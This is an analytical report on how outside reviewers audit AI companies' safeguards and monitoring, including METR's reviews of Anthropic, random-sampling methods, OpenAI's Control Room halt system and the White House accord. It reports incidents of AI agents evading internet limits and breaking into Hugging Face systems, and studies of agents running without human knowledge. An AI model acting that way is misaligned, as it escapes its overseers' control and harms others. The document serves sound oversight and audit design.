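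That last kind of evidence exists only for released models. A company's most capable model is often available only to its own staff, and reviewers then don't have the check that settled the question for Opus 4.6.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's November 2026 assessment drew on three such unreleased models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Over 11 weeks, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

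The central calculation used Anthropic's index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An outsider with only public scores would have underestimated the acceleration.

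Staff told METR about much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up by as much as its individual employees do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length METR's account of its access to Anthropic. METR saw data on training, computing, staff numbers and code output, and interviewed about 15 key employees. The two organizations agreed beforehand on a wide scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company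 about measuring the speed-up in AI R&D.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose how much access it had received, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material. The findings did depend on it, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

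Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but the redactions also remove the evidence that would best allow others to judge Anthropic's position, and no outsider can tell how much of the removed text needed protecting.

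METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not have reached that finding from the public version alone, so access to the private record was useful despite the redactions.

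| Review | What METR tested | What METR read | What staff told METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Length of software tasks that Claude models could complete (measured earlier) | Full report, internal critique, samples of test data | Checklist answers, written replies, one interview |
| METR, March 2026 | Task length and cheating by Opus 4.6 | Full report, internal critique | Replies to more than two dozen questions |
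| METR, May 2026 | Opus 4.6, in evaluations not made for this review | Survey questions, internal critique, some internal monitoring results | Summaries of the follow-up conversations, other written replies |
| METR, November 2026 | Rate of progress, calculated from Anthropic's scores | Scores for unreleased models, data on computing and code, staff polls | About 15 interviews, frequent discussions with two researchers |

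Over the reviews in the table, METR got far more to read and more people to talk to, but its independent testing remained a small part of each review. METR did the November calculation itself, using Anthropic's scores.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR did more of its own testing in a separate project. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

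The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's agreement with Anthropic, which included a veto. But they did decide which private information could appear in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have left the project without public notice before approving that information. Nothing indicates that one did, but if a fifth company had joined, received a bad private assessment and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same four names. The option to leave unnoticed can create a selection effect among companies, just as a distributor's choice can among depots.

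METR acknowledged a second pressure, the need to stay on good terms with the companies, which its work depends on. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and most reviewers would drop a claim they couldn't defend. Still, the omissions favor the companies, and readers need comparisons to learn whether one company's safeguards are better than another's.

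Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model design. Reviewers with this access can search for evidence instead of waiting for the company to choose it. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement.

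### The platforms missing from the list

Reviewers also depend on the company to know where its safeguards should be running. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of anything they would have flagged, so nobody checking those records would have noticed a problem.

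Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. It had used a model to search the affected conversations. Its staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company said its February report had not considered these platforms, and it raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist.

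METR could hardly have caught the overlooked platforms, because its May review covered the section on automated research and not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a reviewer of those two sections would have been reading a report written by people who had missed the platforms. Employee-level access might have helped, but Anthropic's own staff had that access in February and still missed them.

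The case also shows that a high coverage figure can leave out an important gap. If a company's models had handled 100 billion exchanges in those 11 months (an invented figure), a gap of 133 million would have been about 0.13 per cent. The company could have accurately reported that its filters covered more than 99.8 per cent of traffic, even though every contractor was using a model without them. A coverage claim therefore needs to describe the traffic not covered as well as give a percentage.

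In March METR advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. If the monitored tenth is a random sample, it can give a fair estimate of common misbehaviour, but like the physicians' checks on Nolla's acne prescriptions it will miss most rare events. If it consists of particular teams or kinds of work, it may not be representative even of common misbehaviour. METR also recommended a broad analysis of how Anthropic uses AI internally and what opportunities for sabotage this creates, which could be the start of a full list of sites.

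Outsiders have also started to ask about the scope of companies' searches. After Anthropic reported security incidents involving its models, US Rep. Casar asked in a letter which period, models and types of test the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). He also asked whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

### How a showcase could arise by accident

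Nobody has documented a showcase site inside an AI company. The account that follows is an inference from how companies and reviews work.

Suppose a company wants to monitor the AI agents its employees use. It starts with the programming tool that most engineers use, because that covers the most activity soonest. Some researchers launch agents with their own scripts, and the company plans to cover those later. When outside reviewers arrive, the engineers who built the safeguard brief them, since they know it best, and demonstrate it on the tool they built it for. The reviewers have three weeks, and on the first day they agree with the company on what to examine, choosing from a list of systems the company drew up. The researchers' scripts are not on the list because nobody responsible for the safeguard has ever worked with them.

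In an invented example, 70 per cent of the agents' activity goes through the main tool. The safeguard runs on 98 per cent of that activity and catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour there. If misbehaviour is equally common everywhere, the share caught across the company is

0.70 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.62

so the reviewers see a safeguard that catches 90 per cent, while the company as a whole catches 62. If misbehaviour is twice as common in the unmonitored scripts, because researchers give those agents more freedom, the figure falls to about 47 per cent. Every person in the story has behaved sensibly.

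METR has described arrangements that partly resemble this. It lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to defeat "a subset" of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. In the November assessment, the two sides agreed the scope of interviews beforehand, and METR worked mostly with specialists. These are normal ways to organise a review, and they do not show that the systems left out were worse.

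There is also evidence that companies do not show reviewers only their best work. Both three-week exercises found new weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI let METR report them. A company may also put its strongest safeguards on its most dangerous models, and send reviewers to those models, because the risk is greatest there. The reviewed systems would then be better protected than the rest, but for a good reason. Or the company may send reviewers to the systems it is least sure of, and they would then see worse-than-average protection.

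No published study appears to have measured whether the teams, tools or models that outside reviewers see at AI companies have better safeguards than the others. METR's list of publications has no title that suggests such a comparison. In one case, the contractor platforms, which reviewers had not examined, turned out to be worse protected. That gap was discovered because something had gone wrong there, so the case cannot show how common such gaps are.

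## Audits that can detect an unrepresentative site

Nobody has compared the AI systems that reviewers see with the ones they don't, but economists have made a similar comparison for pollution. They checked auditors' reports in the Indian state of Gujarat against new measurements, then changed the auditors' working conditions to see whether the reports improved.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

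Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose an audit firm, negotiated the fee and paid it. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

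Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They drew 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
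- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew the percentage, but nobody announced the visits, which typically took place ten days after the auditor's own.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

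Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system and repeated the auditors' measurements. For 29 per cent of readings, the auditors had reported pollution as within the legal limit when it was above it. For particulates, the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it.

Auditors had apparently invented many of the readings. They placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the particulate limit, where the repeat measurements found only 19 per cent. If the plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, the repeat measurements would also have placed them in that band. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, but a full audit cost about 40,000, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*,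 a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials. Many auditors probably skipped some of the tests because the fee was too low to cover them all.

The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

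The plants responded by polluting less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

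The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also support one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still have bribed its randomly assigned auditor. If each plant had a separate one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who filed false readings at ten plants would have had an 89 per cent chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them.

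In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study. J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results from similar reforms in other industries, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere. Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because two people with the same instruments should get roughly the same reading, so reviewers can copy the method only for safeguards with equally clear results.

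### Why 59 random sites are enough to find a common gap

Random selection also lets a reviewer draw conclusions about sites that nobody visited. Suppose a company has many thousands of sites and 5 per cent of them lack a safeguard. Each site drawn at random has a 95 per cent chance of having the safeguard. The chance that 59 draws include at least one site without it is

1 − 0.95^59 = 0.951

or just over 95 per cent. With 58 draws it would be just under. Rarer gaps need larger samples.

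| Share of sites without the safeguard | Random draws needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are almost the same for ten thousand sites as for ten million. When there are few sites, the reviewer needs fewer draws. If three of the chemicals distributor's fifty depots had no second check, the inspector would have to visit 31 depots for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three.

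If all 59 randomly chosen sites have the safeguard, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all sites lack it, but can't conclude that every site has it. If one of the 59 lacks it, the share of all sites without it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewer always notices a missing safeguard. A reviewer who noticed only four times in five would need to check 74 sites instead of 59 for the same confidence.

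Sites that the company picks don't offer the same assurance as a random sample. If 50 of its 1,000 sites lacked the safeguard, the company could show a reviewer the other 950 before it had to reveal the gap. Visiting 500 company-picked sites instead of 59 would make the report look more thorough without making it more informative about the rest.

Reviewers also have good reasons to pick some sites deliberately, such as the one where a failure would do the most harm or one that staff complain about. This is often the quickest way to find faults, but it cannot show how common they are. A reviewer who uses both methods should report the two sets of results separately.

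### Checking the list

A random sample can only include sites on the list it is drawn from. Suppose a company uses 1,000 AI tools but lists only 900, and the 100 it leaves out have no safeguard. A reviewer could examine all 900 listed tools and find nothing wrong.

A reviewer can check whether a list is complete by tracing records kept for another purpose back to it. The distributor's haulage invoices would show every address that sent out hazardous goods. An AI company has records of which computers were busy, which staff could use which models, and which contractors it paid. If the reviewer draws 59 entries at random from such records and finds the matching system on the list every time, fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded activities probably come from unlisted systems. Starting from payments to contractors might have exposed the platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off.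 Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking a company's use of computing power to find out whether it has built any important AI system that the auditors have not assessed. The technique is still difficult, and it would miss anything that was also missing from the computing records.

Before their study in Gujarat could begin, Duflo and colleagues had to work out which plants were required to submit audits, because the board had no definitive list. They started with 2,771 plants that the board classed as highly polluting, selected 633 that seemed to qualify, and removed 160 after collecting more information. Each year, about 30 per cent of the remaining 473 submitted no audit. Some had closed, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked a penalty. A sample of only the submitted reports would have missed these plants, so the researchers tried to include every plant in their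 final pollution survey, whether or not it had filed an audit.

### Testing a 35-second halt

OpenAI has published a safeguard claim specific enough to test in this way. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job from its AI model within 35 seconds of receiving an order. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job, such as a training experiment, receives an identification number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program sends its number to Control Room, which then refuses further requests.

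The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room is designed to refuse all requests if it fails. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, and the company has separate ways to shut down its public products.

Suppose OpenAI invites a reviewer to a demonstration. An engineer starts a job and orders it to stop, and the output ends 20 seconds later. The reviewer has learned that the mechanism can work, which is useful evidence about its design. But the engineer probably picked a simple job, the people who built the system were in the room, and the staff on duty knew when the order would come.

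The size of the job could matter too. If, for example, each copy of the model renews its permission every 35 seconds, at a different moment from the others, a job with one copy would stop after an average of 17.5 seconds. A job with 100 copies would stop completely only when the last permission expired, which would take more than 34 seconds about 94 per cent of the time. A demonstration with a small job would therefore provide little evidence about whether large jobs stay within the limit when the system is busy.

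Randomly timed tests on real jobs would give much stronger evidence. The reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Obtain the list of running jobs and compare it with separate records of which computers are busy.
2. Draw 59 random moments over three months, without telling OpenAI what they are.
3. At each moment, draw one running job at random and have an authorised employee send the halt order immediately.
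4. Use the logs of the software that runs the model to measure the time from the order to the last output.

If all 59 jobs stopped within 35 seconds, the reviewer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of jobs would take longer. That is weaker than OpenAI's claim, which gives 35 seconds as the maximum. Having the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent would take longer requires 299 tests without a failure. The draw would favour long jobs, because a job that runs for a week is more likely to be running at a random moment than one that runs for a minute. That seems reasonable, since a long job gives a misbehaving model more time to do damage.

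The reviewer should also check what the job does after the output stops. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own program may keep running without the model, so a command the model already issued might still take effect.

The list of jobs matters here as well, because a job without a number would never appear in the draw. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in Russian, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room. The reviewer would need to see how these checks work.

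### The time before the order

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, but the dangerous part may come earlier. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitoring system noticed and a person acknowledged the alert, but the job did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

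Control Room is meant to fix the last step, but a person or program still has to decide to use it. In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If that rule still applies, a job could run for more than half an hour after an alert without anyone breaking a rule.

Staged incidents would test the whole process. The reviewer could have a harmless job imitate forbidden behaviour, such as trying to reach a dummy internet address, at a random time unknown to the staff on duty, and measure how long it takes until the job is halted. Each exercise takes up staff time, so a reviewer might run only 29, which gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure if the process fails one time in ten.

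Halting real jobs costs money. If each test wasted $2,000 of computing (an invented figure), 59 tests would cost $118,000 and 299 would cost about $600,000. Stopping a job that helps to monitor others could also leave a model unwatched, so OpenAI would have to identify any such jobs and test them separately. Anyone who can halt jobs at will could sabotage research, so the reviewer should only choose the job, and an employee should send the order. Testing how the system behaves when Control Room fails would be even more disruptive, since it would stop every job that depends on Control Room. The reviewer could limit that test to one randomly chosen group of computers.

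OpenAI could avoid interrupting work by copying each sampled job and halting the copy. That would be a reasonable compromise for its largest training runs, although a copy might use fewer computers than the original and stop faster.

When CIOL wrote about Control Room, OpenAI had not published independent test results, how many jobs it had halted, or how many of those halts followed false alarms. Recording how long every real halt takes would require almost no effort. Those records would cover only jobs that someone had decided to stop, so they would supplement random tests but not replace them.

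### Which check finds which distortion

The same approach works for other safeguards, but no single check detects everything that can make a site unrepresentative.

| What distorts the result | Check that can reveal it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Random draw from a full site list | Gaps too rare for the sample size |
| Selection effect | Tracing independent records back to the list | Sites missing from both |
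| Resource effect | Comparing staff, budgets and equipment at visited sites with those elsewhere | Informal help, such as an expert on call |
| Resource effect | Returning on a random date after the review | Extra help that the organisation keeps in place until then |
| Observation effect | Unannounced repeat tests | Changes in behaviour once people, or an AI model, recognise the test |
| Observation effect | Independent data that continue when nobody is visiting | Anything the data do not measure |
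| Observation effect | Off-site interviews | Facts that workers don't know or are afraid to tell |
| Version mismatch | Matching the reviewed code or model to the one in use | Faults in the matched version, and later changes |

Halting randomly chosen live jobs without notice would address several of these problems at once. The company couldn't choose which job is tested or add staff beforehand, and the test would be run on the version in use. Testing a copy instead would lose that last advantage. Neither test would reveal a job missing from the list used for the random draw.

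Most of these checks need the organisation's cooperation, but reviewers can still use off-site interviews and some independent data, such as Zou's satellite readings, when a company refuses access. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent may be employees who report problems themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for these employees and rewards for disclosing hidden computing.

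### Who picks the sample in the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call the showcase problem at AI companies "portfolio blindness", meaning that auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. In January 2026 they proposed grading audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length and rough cost | How auditors get their evidence |
|---|---|---|
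| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system; largely trusting the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Tests, internal records and interviews; assuming that the areas sampled are representative |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system or decision |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams; regular unannounced inspections |

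Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and should be able to catch a company that had selected favourable results. But their description of AAL-2 does not specify who chooses the sample, and they mention random sampling of logs only as a safeguard for the highest levels.

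Waiting until after AAL-2 to draw records at random seems too late, because random sampling takes no new technology and AAL-2 auditors already receive samples of training logs. If they chose those samples at random, they would not have to assume that the sampled areas represent the rest of the company's list. They would still have to trust the list itself, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at lower levels to take claims about total computing largely on trust.

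### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The six companies have since agreed to hire auditors. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It fits on a single page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

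Each company agreed to four layers of protection: controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the external auditor is to assess whether the controls and monitoring are working as intended. Watching one demonstration would not answer that, because the question is how a safeguard operates. But the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Neither account of the accord mentions who chooses the systems an auditor examines, which would leave that choice to each company's contract.

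Stan lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each must hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. The minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and by then each company should also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Companies that keep to these dates will sign contracts with auditors at least a month before the standards are due. An auditor who agrees in December to a fixed list of systems could find in January that the standards also apply to others.

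A few lines in the contract would prevent this by giving the auditor the right to draw the sample at any time, to see records that can show whether the company's list is complete, and to publish the number of requests the company refused. The companies could make these terms standard, since they have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. So could the federal task force that is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February.

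### OpenAI's first contracts

OpenAI has already signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI promised access to model versions, source code and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs".

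OpenAI still controls much of the selection. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessment team and choose which staff they interview. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI pre-approves. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it describes for Apollo and Transluce would matter regardless of the source.

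METR's assessments will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is a sensible target because the largest run may carry the most risk. But it may also have the most engineers watching it, so good results there could not be assumed to hold for smaller runs.

Apollo will examine, among other things, the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as promising access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data in the first stage. To rule out a rate of one attempt per 1,000 internal sessions, Apollo would need to examine about 3,000 sessions drawn at random and recognise every attempt in them. Sessions that OpenAI selected could not support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the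 agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

None of these arrangements is as independent as the Gujarat system, in which plants could not choose their auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that many AI assessors are small and can become dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the assessed company to pay the assessor at AAL-3 and above. The six companies could pay into a common pool now, but random assignment would be harder because few organisations can assess an advanced AI model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its experiment.

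### Confidentiality

A random draw could select a company's most secret project, and an auditor who works for several rivals might carry information between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, such as requiring auditors to work only on company premises, or limiting sensitive material to a few people under strict non-disclosure agreements.

Some tests need little information. To halt a random job, the reviewer needs its number and the times of the order and the last output, but not the job's purpose. Checking that the list of jobs is complete is harder to keep confidential, because computing records show how large a company's projects are. An auditor may have to see those records and publish only the conclusion.

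If a company still refuses some requests, the auditor can report how many. Suppose the auditor draws 59 systems, the company withholds four, and the other 55 pass. The failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 6.8 per cent. Replacing the four with systems that the company is willing to show would hide that uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is milder. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions.

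### Cost

Proper audits cost more than superficial ones. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the repeat measurements cost extra. The old audits were cheap partly because auditors skipped some of the work.

The required sample hardly grows with the size of the company, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests, and 2,995 live tests would be impractical for most safeguards. Reviewers will need logs for those safeguards and will have to accept that the logs may be incomplete. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitored, so a few hundred tests of whether the monitoring works should be a modest addition.

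Random samples can also let human reviewers check a large body of work by reading a small part of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers investigated on site for six days and had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which often made errors. If the agents had misjudged 1 per cent of all the records, a person who read 299 drawn at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

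### Disruption

Surprise tests interrupt useful work, and a research team that loses a day's computing to an audit will be annoyed. A reviewer can limit the disruption by capping the number of tests per team and letting teams postpone a test if the reviewer picks the new time. If teams could cancel tests, the sample might miss the busiest jobs, which may be the hardest to stop.

OpenAI's monitoring system can already order a halt at any time, so the company's researchers need to be able to recover from one. A team that would lose a week's work in a test would lose as much in a real emergency, and the person deciding whether to stop the job would know that.
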